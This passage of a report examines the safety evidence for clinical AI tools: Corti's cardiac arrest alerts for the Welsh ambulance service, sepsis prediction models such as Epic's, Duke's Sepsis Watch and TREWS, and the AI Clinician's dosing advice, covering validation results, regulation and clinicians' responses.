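Call-takers recognised 600 of the 654 arrests but started CPR instructions in only 414 calls, so at least 186 recognised arrests went without them. Some callers may not have needed instructions, since a quarter were healthcare workers, and 25 could not reach the patient. Even so, the gap is large enough that finding out why call-takers gave no instructions might have saved more lives than a better alert.

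### Studying the Welsh call centre

ASSIST, the Welsh project in York's assurance programme, started in December 2020, according to LifeStories Magazine (2022). It brought together the ambulance service, Corti, the University of York and human factors specialists.

The team used the SEIPS model to trace how people, tasks, tools, the physical environment, the organisation and the external environment affect one another. For example, a call-taker must notice a warning on the screen (a tool) while asking the required questions (a task) in a noisy room (the physical environment) and trying to meet a manager's targets for call length (the organisation). A change to any of these could alter how the call-taker responds, even if the software stays the same.

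According to Preston and colleagues, the researchers gathered information through observation and interviews, and drew up a "people map" of everyone with a stake in the system. In the ASSIST protocol, they planned 15–20 interviews with call-takers, paramedics, managers, IT workers and other staff. The questions covered changes to working practices, training, how much autonomy the software should have, and how to investigate incidents involving it. The team used this work to define the conditions in which the software would operate and the safety requirements for the whole service.

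Language was a hazard specific to Wales. The software would have to understand Welsh as well as English, but few people report cardiac arrests in Welsh, so there would be few recordings to train it on. Corti's earlier pilots suggest that the software has less of an advantage over call-takers when it has less training data. *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence*, a report by the European Emergency Number Association and Corti, describes tests on recorded calls in France and Italy. With under 100 hours of training data in each language, the software's advantage was 5.5 percentage points in France and 3.9 in Italy. In Copenhagen, with more than 7,000 hours, it was nearly 12.

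The Copenhagen trial suggests other hazards that a Welsh safety case would need to address.

| Hazard | Reason for concern | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A call-taker treats the absence of an alert as reassurance | The software missed 15% of arrests in live calls | Simulated arrests in which no alert appears |
| A call-taker ignores a correct alert | 22 arrests went unrecognised with an alert on the screen | Simulated calls with a realistic share of false alerts |
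| A false alert takes an ambulance away from another patient | 82% of alerts shown were false, and journeys in rural Wales are long | Estimates of the delay to other patients |
| The software stops working and nobody notices | Undersized servers left a quarter of Copenhagen's calls unprocessed | Tests of server capacity and of a visible failure warning |

### The clinical safety case and the English standards

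Sujan and colleagues planned to build the clinical safety case in three steps. First, they would analyse the hazards and outline an argument for how the service would control them. They would then translate the resulting requirements into specific requirements for the software and its screen. Finally, they would test the system in a simulated call centre, measuring how quickly call-takers recognised an arrest and acted, and how heavy their workload felt. Because people may disagree about what risk is acceptable, the team also set the more modest aim of making the remaining risks explicit.

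Two standards from NHS Digital, then the English health service's technology body, require clinical safety cases for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, here Corti, and DCB0160 to the organisation deploying the product, which would have been the ambulance service. This division makes sense because Corti can measure how often its software detects an arrest, but only the ambulance service can work out how an extra dispatch would affect its other patients.

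Wales runs its own health service, so a standard issued for England does not automatically bind a Welsh ambulance trust. The ASSIST protocol cites both standards to explain what a clinical safety case is, but does not describe them as mandatory in Wales. UK data protection law and the common-law duty of confidentiality did apply, and caused the project far more difficulty.

### Eighteen months of negotiation over data

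Corti needed recordings of Welsh emergency calls to adapt and test its software. The ambulance service already had them, and its initial agreements with Corti relied on being able to anonymise them. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) reports that the service could not do this reliably, because there were too many recordings and because a voice can identify someone even when no name is mentioned.

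The team then looked for another legal basis for sharing the calls. It decided against asking callers for consent, because contacting people about such a distressing event could harm them. Health workers can normally assume that patients agree to have their information shared for their own care, but testing software for safety does not count as direct care. The team informally consulted the data protection regulator and Wales's digital health body, but received no formal advice beyond an acknowledgement that the case did not fit existing guidelines.

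One solution was to run the software on the ambulance service's own computers, so that the recordings would stay there. Corti doubted whether a local copy, cut off from its usual development platform, was feasible. Rees and colleagues also saw a risk that this would shift the burden of safety assurance from Corti to the ambulance service. That would undermine the division of work in the English standards, since the service lacked the expertise to assure the software.

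The negotiations took more than 18 months of a two-year project. According to York's project page, the safety requirements are complete and the safety case has been started, but the software still has to be adapted and tested. The team had studied the people and their work, but it still needed evidence that the software could handle Welsh calls.

### Use since the trial

Corti's announcement is titled *The NHS implements artificial intelligence to support emergency calls in Wales*. However, the University of York's *More than research*, a profile of the ambulance service's head of research, states that the service has not yet deployed the software and that existing data-sharing mechanisms are insufficient for practical deployment. The profile is more credible because it draws on the organisation that would have used the software. It also presents the project as a success, because the ambulance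 service learned what it would need for future AI systems.

In its announcement, Corti also says its software could reduce undetected arrests by more than 40%. This matches the results on the Copenhagen recordings, where the software missed 146 arrests and the call-takers missed 253, but the trial found no such reduction when call-takers used the software.

There is still little research on emergency calls compared with other uses of AI in this field. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes 59 studies, of which only three concern recognising an arrest or organising the emergency response. Two of those are the Copenhagen studies. A more favourable review with the same title, from November 2025, attributes improved survival to AI-assisted dispatch together with phone apps that alert nearby responders and drones that deliver defibrillators,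 so this claim is weak evidence for alerts like Corti's.

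## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospitalisations a year in the United States, and mortality rises by about 4% with each hour treatment is delayed, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Treatment begins with antibiotics and fluids, which a hospital can give quickly once someone suspects sepsis.

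Sepsis is hard to recognise early because its first signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, also occur in many other illnesses, and no single test confirms or rules it out. Even in hindsight, doctors disagree about who had sepsis and when it began. Many researchers use the Sepsis-3 criteria, which count a patient as septic if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened at around the same time. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that these criteria leave out anyone whose sepsis nobody treated. Those patients might gain the most from an alert.

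Three American systems scan electronic health records for signs of sepsis. Epic sells health record software to hospitals and supplies the Epic Sepsis Model with it. Duke University Hospital built Sepsis Watch for its own emergency department, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). All three are clinical decision support systems, but they differ in who receives the alert and what that person must do next.

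### From risk score to alert

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression. It gave each item of patient information a fixed weight, added up the weighted items and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculated every 15 minutes. The score represents the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

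The software raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, set it at 6, so an estimated 6% chance of sepsis was enough to trigger an alert.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, or about 7%.

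They measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it, using the usual measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model achieved 0.63. The company's documentation and its studies with other health systems had given figures of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

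At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 with sepsis. In 660 of the 843 cases it caught, clinicians had given antibiotics promptly anyway. The alert could have made the most difference in the other 183. These are 7% of all the sepsis cases at Michigan, although some news reports imply that they are 7% of the cases that clinicians missed.

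The model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. For 1,000 hospitalisations with Michigan's rate of sepsis, this gives the following results.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 flagged patients, 22 have sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. About 5 of those 22 have not received prompt antibiotics, so staff would have to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might speed up. The real workload could be greater, because the table counts each hospitalisation once and a patient can trigger several alerts.

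### Epic's reply and the second version

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's response. The company said Michigan's threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but was too low for attending doctors and ward nurses. It argued that each hospital has to tune the threshold for its own users, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients clinicians might have missed.

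Different users need different thresholds, as Epic said, but Michigan's was within the range the company recommended. Raising it would have reduced false alerts, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would then have missed more. With an AUROC of 0.63, no threshold offers a good compromise between false alerts and missed cases.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that the company had identified cases from billing codes alone.

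A more fundamental weakness was that the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate in a retrospective test while giving the doctor no new information. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites an evaluation in which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. At one large health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts in 2023.

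Performance also varied between hospitals and over time. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan Medicine found that alerts rose sharply across 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

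Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own patient records. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2023–25 on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. The researchers compared the sites at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers per 1,000 encounters.

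| Health system | Sepsis cases | Correctly flagged | Missed | Falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 |

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get too many alerts or miss too many patients. The model was weakest at Michigan and Oregon, whose specialist hospitals treat more complicated cases.

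The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour. The researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available, which removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those cases as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Among the cases the new version caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected). Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but could not make them more accurate. Wong and colleagues therefore suggest a bedside check by a nurse or a brief team discussion to separate true alerts from false ones.

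According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The four-system study did not measure whether either version reduced deaths.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that Duke's earlier software for detecting deteriorating patients had worn out the staff with alarms and had not improved outcomes. When clinicians proposed a new sepsis project in 2015, the hospital brought together data scientists, doctors, nurses and IT managers, who gathered requirements from staff before writing any code.

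They found that 68% of sepsis cases occurred within 24 hours of a patient's arrival in the emergency department, so they started in that department. They also learned that patients often received some of the recommended treatment but not the follow-up items due after three and six hours. Earlier detection alone would not have solved this problem.

The team decided to send the alerts to rapid response nurses, who already helped with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. A nurse reviews the patients on a tablet or phone, then calls the emergency physician about any who meet the criteria for sepsis or are at high risk. The physician must confirm the diagnosis before the patient moves to the treatment list, which tracks the three- and six-hour items. The nurse also writes a note in the health record so the admitting doctor can complete any remaining items.

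Repeated meetings with these nurses changed the design. In the first version, users could "snooze" a patient, who then disappeared from the application for 12 hours. The second version kept every patient visible in one of four lists. The developers had planned a dashboard to display the model's output, but it became a tool for managing the whole process.

Sepsis Watch launched in November 2018. Its neural network updates each patient's risk every hour, and a separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria. Like Epic's first model, the network uses antibiotics as an input. Its developers included clinicians' actions because doing so improved accuracy. The objection to Epic's model applies here too, but it probably matters less at Duke, where the nurse also follows up patients the physician already suspects have sepsis.

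This arrangement created work that the original dashboard idea had not included. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* gives daily averages of 14 patients who met the criteria and 7 at high risk. That implies about 21 telephone calls a day, which the nurses had to fit around urgent duties elsewhere in the hospital. In each call, a nurse who was not treating the patient asked a busy physician to reconsider the case. Sendak and colleagues report that the hospital had to invest heavily in defining roles, training staff and building trust among them.

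There is little evidence on whether patients benefited. The review credits Sepsis Watch with better adherence to treatment guidelines, but the figures it cites, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics on time, date from before the launch. Sendak and colleagues report that staff used the system and that it ran reliably, and they describe a plan to evaluate its effects.

### How clinicians used TREWS

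When TREWS flags a patient, the treating clinician can open a page in the health record showing the factors that may have contributed to the alert, and then confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. Unlike an ordinary pop-up, which clinicians can close without giving an opinion, this page prompts them for a judgement and records when they make it.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes interviews with 20 clinicians at a 285-bed community hospital, where TREWS had replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria. When the interviews began in October 2018, the emergency department had used TREWS for 11 months and the wards for 6. The clinicians saw themselves as working with the system, not handing over their judgement to it, and could come to trust it through experience without understanding the machine learning. All 20 used TREWS in their daily work,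 so the interviews are less informative about colleagues who ignored it.

### The mortality analysis

The best-known evidence on outcomes is a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that the study covered over 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* gives a larger total, 764,000 encounters at five hospitals, and expresses the difference as an 18% lower chance of death. Together, the two mortality differences imply a death rate of roughly 15% with a prompt response and 18% without one.

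The software had flagged the patients in both groups, so the study compared prompt responses with late or absent ones, not hospitals that had TREWS with hospitals that lacked it. It also did not randomise which alerts got a prompt response. Clinicians may respond sooner on quiet wards, where patients also get better care in other ways. Clinicians may also be quicker to confirm sepsis in patients with typical symptoms, whose illness is easier to treat.

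Suppose, hypothetically, that responding promptly to an alert does not affect mortality. Among 1,000 septic patients on quiet shifts, 12% die, compared with 20% of 1,000 on busy shifts. Clinicians respond promptly to 75% of alerts on quiet shifts and 35% on busy ones. Mortality is then 14.5% among patients whose alerts got a prompt response and 17.8% among the others. The differences between quiet and busy shifts alone would produce a gap about as large as the one Adams and colleagues found.

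Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and severity of illness, but probably not for everything that makes a shift busy or a case confusing. Bias could also make the benefit look smaller if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients. The study makes a benefit plausible but does not prove it, although Suchi Saria, who founded Bayesian Health to sell TREWS, said that its deployments "proved it works at the bedside", according to Healthcare Dive.

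A randomised trial would assign patients or wards to have their alerts shown or hidden, as the Copenhagen researchers did with emergency calls. Some other sepsis alerts have been tested in trials. The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that the alert sped up treatment at one hospital, but not that it reduced deaths.

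*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). This average supports the use of sepsis alerts in general, but a hospital cannot tell from it whether a particular product will work on its wards.

### When an alert is a medical device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as patient records. It must support health professionals or give them recommendations. The professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on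 the software.

Sepsis alerts have been hard to classify under medical device rules. Duke's developers worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch qualified as exempt decision support. In 2022, the FDA published guidance that listed sepsis prediction tools as devices, TechTarget reported, but by then hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's model. Under that guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion for exemption, which covers support for professionals. The concern about time-critical software is reasonable, because a clinician in a hurry has less time to check an alert and may be more prone to automation bias.

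The FDA issued its latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January 2026, replacing a version issued three weeks earlier. National Law Review found that the 2026 revision removed most of the wording on time-critical decisions, but at least one passage still excludes software for those decisions from the exemption. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the products the FDA still treats as devices. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company planning to sell a sepsis alert would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

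### The 2026 clearance of TREWS

The FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's commercial version of TREWS on 30 April. In a headline, CIDRAP called it the first AI-based early warning system for sepsis to get clearance, although the FDA had already authorised another AI product, Sepsis ImmunoScore. ImmunoScore makes a single prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, while Bayesian's device monitors adults throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

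The company tested its device on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, and physicians reviewed every record that might show sepsis. For sensitivity, it had set a target of a 95% confidence interval with a lower end above 80%. The device missed this target, flagging 185 of 233 sepsis cases (79.4%, interval 74.2% to 84.6%). It met the equivalent target for specificity, at 89.5%. The FDA cleared the device on the evidence as a whole, including the accuracy of individual flags.

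Of Bayesian's 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. This figure is not directly comparable with the 12% for Epic's first model at Michigan, which counts hospitalisations rather than individual alerts. Counted by encounter, about 19% of Bayesian's flagged patients had sepsis, even though sepsis was less than half as common as at Michigan. This comparison is still only approximate because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

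A flag counted as correct if it appeared within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. Some correct flags may therefore have come too late to be a warning, and the published summary does not separate these from the early ones.

Bayesian also ran human factors tests of whether users could understand the device and perform critical tasks with it. The FDA's summary reports a satisfactory result without giving the number of participants or their errors. The company plans to monitor the accuracy of the flags after release, investigate any decline and inform users. The summary does not mention monitoring how often clinicians respond to the flags.

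## The AI Clinician: a safety case for treatment advice in intensive care

Intensive care staff usually know without a sepsis alert that a patient may need treatment. The harder question is how much of each treatment to give, and researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend doses. They later worked with safety engineers at the University of York to find out how often its advice was dangerous, and tested whether doctors would notice.

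### Fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Staff raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. With too little treatment, the organs can fail. Excess fluid collects in the body and also damages organs, while too much vasopressor can raise the pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

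Traditionally, doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). They give fluid until it stops helping, then add vasopressors if the pressure is still too low. As Habli and colleagues explained in 2020, it is becoming clear that one target does not suit every patient, and specialists still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the stage at which fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, die in hospital.

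### Learning a policy from old records

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the best results. Experimenting on real patients this way would be unacceptable, so Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital. They divided each record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments.

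A clustering algorithm then sorted these snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients, called states, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which describes an interface for the system. The researchers divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five ranges each, giving 25 possible actions. The reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if the patient had died.

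The records show how often each action in each state led to each of the other states. In simplified form, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* is:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients who moved from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*. V(s′) is the value of the best action in the new state, or the final reward if the record ends there. The algorithm starts with any set of choices, calculates their values, switches each state to its best action and repeats until the choices stop changing. The result is a policy, a table with one recommended pair of doses for each state.

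Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose the one with the best worst-case estimate on patients held back from training, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations.

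### Why a test on old records can mislead

No patient had been treated using the policy. The researchers estimated its results from patients treated by doctors, giving more weight to those whose treatment was closer to the policy's recommendations. This method, called off-policy evaluation, avoids putting anyone at risk, but few patients' treatment matches the policy for long. A patient followed for 72 hours has 18 decision points. If doctors independently agreed with the policy 60% of the time at each one, only about 1 patient in 10,000 would match throughout, or about 8 of the 79,073. Real decisions are not independent, so the true number would differ, but an estimate for a policy that departs from normal practice can easily depend on very few patients.

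Mortality may have been lower among patients with matching doses because they were less ill. If a patient is only mildly ill, the doctor gives no vasopressor, the policy recommends none, and the patient survives. A doctor who departs from the usual dose may be responding to a complication that the 48 variables do not capture. As with the prompt responses to TREWS alerts, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the patient's condition.

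The size of the claimed improvement is also a reason for doubt. If survival counts as +100 and death as −100, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 22%, and 84.5 to about 8%. It is hard to believe that better doses of two existing treatments would prevent almost two-thirds of deaths when, as Komorowski and colleagues noted, 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed. The researchers also acknowledged that the program sometimes had laboratory results that the doctors had not yet received.

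A critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that researchers in this field work with relatively little oversight, and set out to examine the treatment recommended for individual patients. This is the right check because good average results can hide dangerous advice. Habli and colleagues pointed out that the system ignores a patient's earlier states, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against normal practice. It also lacks any information that isn't recorded, so it might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. Five years after the original paper, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described evaluation as a severe challenge for this kind of research.

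### Four hazards and the rules derived from them

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies the principles of AMLAS, York's method for assuring machine-learning components, to the AI Clinician. AMLAS needs safety requirements precise enough to test, but experts do not agree on the correct treatment for sepsis. The team therefore looked for doses that almost any specialist would consider wrong. They started with underdosing and overdosing of each treatment, then used expert opinion and published research to define four scenarios they could find in the hospital records.

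| Hazard | Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure goes untreated | No vasopressor and little or no fluid when pressure is below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Blood pressure becomes too high | Maximum vasopressor when pressure is above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| A patient short of fluid gets none | No fluid when pressure is 55 or less and venous pressure is 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
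| Fluid builds up in the body | Maximum fluid when pressure is at least 75, venous pressure is at least 15 and the patient has already retained over 10 litres | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The pressures are in mmHg. Venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how full the circulation is. Because doctors have no agreed cut-off for high or low blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. In three scenarios, the AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the human clinicians. For patients short of fluid, the difference was not statistically significant.

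Intensive care staff are unlikely to make a dangerous mistake in more than half of cases of very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients whose organs were working fairly well, so they may have chosen to tolerate it. The records probably also included some dying patients whom staff had deliberately not treated for low pressure. Some patients with a brain haemorrhage need unusually high pressure. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how often clinicians were wrong, which makes it too easy for the software to look safer than the clinicians.

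### Retraining with a safety penalty

The team then retrained the system with a changed reward, subtracting 30 points each time a decision in the training records matched one of the four scenarios. They found this figure by trial and error.

| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions | Share of 984,269 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
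| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained system made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians. It made only 6% fewer than the original system, so about 94% of the unsafe decisions remained. The penalty makes the algorithm less likely to recommend an unsafe dose but does not prevent it from doing so. A separate check that withheld any recommendation matching the four scenarios would have removed all 18,929 unsafe decisions. The counts also come from the training data, so they do not show that the improvement would carry over to new patients.

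Festor and colleagues argued that they had improved safety without substantially harming performance. The AI's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' was 0. They noted that some fall was inevitable because the new reward subtracts points. But if the scale is the same as in 2018, a value of 0 would mean half of the clinicians' patients died, and only 19% of patients in the 2018 development data died within 90 days. The values are therefore poor evidence that performance was good before or after the change.

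Developers can add more rules of this kind, but only for decisions they already know to be unsafe. Festor and colleagues acknowledged that many hazards remained, such as giving rapid fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. A sudden jump in vasopressor dose can also satisfy all four rules. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, treated such a jump as a major hazard in a different dosing model and redesigned that model to control it. The 2022 study also left out other parts of AMLAS, including field testing, so it provides evidence for a safety case but is not a complete safety case.

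### How clinicians responded to the advice

Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed intensive care staff at three London hospitals. Their methods section lists five clinicians and three nurses, although the abstract gives a total of nine. In the first set of interviews, staff described how they treat sepsis. In the second, doctors and nurses thought aloud about the real case of a 45-year-old woman as the researchers revealed her data and the system's advice at three points in time. Only one person took part in both sets.

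Ten hours into her treatment, the system recommended about twice as much fluid as she was receiving and a quarter of the vasopressor. One nurse objected to the extra fluid because the patient was passing little urine and might become overloaded. Another could not understand why the system still recommended a small dose of vasopressor after the blood pressure had reached its target. A junior doctor working at night would follow the advice only if it agreed with their own judgement, and would still prefer a colleague's opinion.

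The interviews also showed that nurses adjust doses within a range that doctors prescribe. Doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and do not choose an hourly dose, so the AI Clinician was designed to advise on a decision that they do not normally make in that form. A study like this before development could have led the developers to consider recommending targets instead.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the advice changes prescriptions. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patient cases on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the patient data that had most influenced it.

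The recommendation alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour compared with no extra information, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85 mL an hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount in both conditions. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice, and some doctors commented that the listed data made little physiological sense. The experiment shows that doctors respond to the advice, but not whether the advice improved their prescriptions, because nobody knows the correct doses.

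### The bedside simulation

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors would stop unsafe recommendations from being carried out. They put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme underdoses or overdoses. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

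| Response | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor stopped it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor stopped it or asked for a senior opinion | 92% | Not reported |

The paper's abstract states that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes requests for a senior opinion. Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations themselves and referred about 7 more to a senior colleague. They neither stopped nor referred the other 6 or so. The researchers assumed that a senior doctor would probably have rejected the referred ones, but did not test this.

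In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to accepting it. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for senior doctors, so the safety of their decisions may depend heavily on having someone to ask.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data from nineteen of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) found that these doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe. It found no clear increase in how often they looked at the explanations on the screen, though the sample was too small to rule one out. They also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. The doctors seem to have recognised unsafe advice mainly by comparing it with the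 dose they already had in mind.

The true success rate on a ward could well be lower. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors also had frequent reminders to be careful.

### The clinician as a safety barrier

Doctors in the simulation stopped most of the extreme errors, which partly supports the argument developers often make that advice cannot do much harm because a clinician can refuse it. Combining this result with the retraining study gives a rough estimate of how many errors would remain. Out of 10,000 recommendations, the retrained system would make about 192 that broke the four rules. If doctors stopped 83% of these, 33 would get through, or 15 if every request for a senior opinion also led to a refusal. Doctors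 would also refuse about 2,840 safe recommendations, so roughly 19 in 20 refusals would be of safe advice. Ward conditions would change these numbers, but unsafe advice would probably be much rarer than in the simulation and so easier to miss.

Refusal also conflicts with the purpose of the system. The AI Clinician can improve treatment only by recommending something the doctor would not have done, but the doctors in the simulation seem to have caught errors because the advice differed from their own plan. Doctors who reject every surprising dose lose the benefit of the system, and if they learn to accept such doses, they become less likely to catch errors. The interviews suggest that many staff would use the advice only when it agreed with them.

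Habli and colleagues described a related dilemma in 2020. A clinician can either work out the best treatment independently, in which case the system adds little, or accept its advice without really checking it. *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) criticised companies that develop software in isolation and then add a clinician as a "bolt-on" safety measure. The clinician may then take the blame for a decision they had no realistic way to check.

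Jia and colleagues designed a workflow in which the doctor records an initial dose before seeing the advice, as in the simulation. This protects the doctor's independent judgement but saves no thinking time. They suggested dropping the step once evaluation had built confidence in the model, but automation bias would become a greater danger at that point. The clinician's power to refuse advice is useful but is not an adequate barrier by itself. It would be better to keep the initial dose step, block known unsafe recommendations automatically, and make sure that junior staff can reach a senior colleague.

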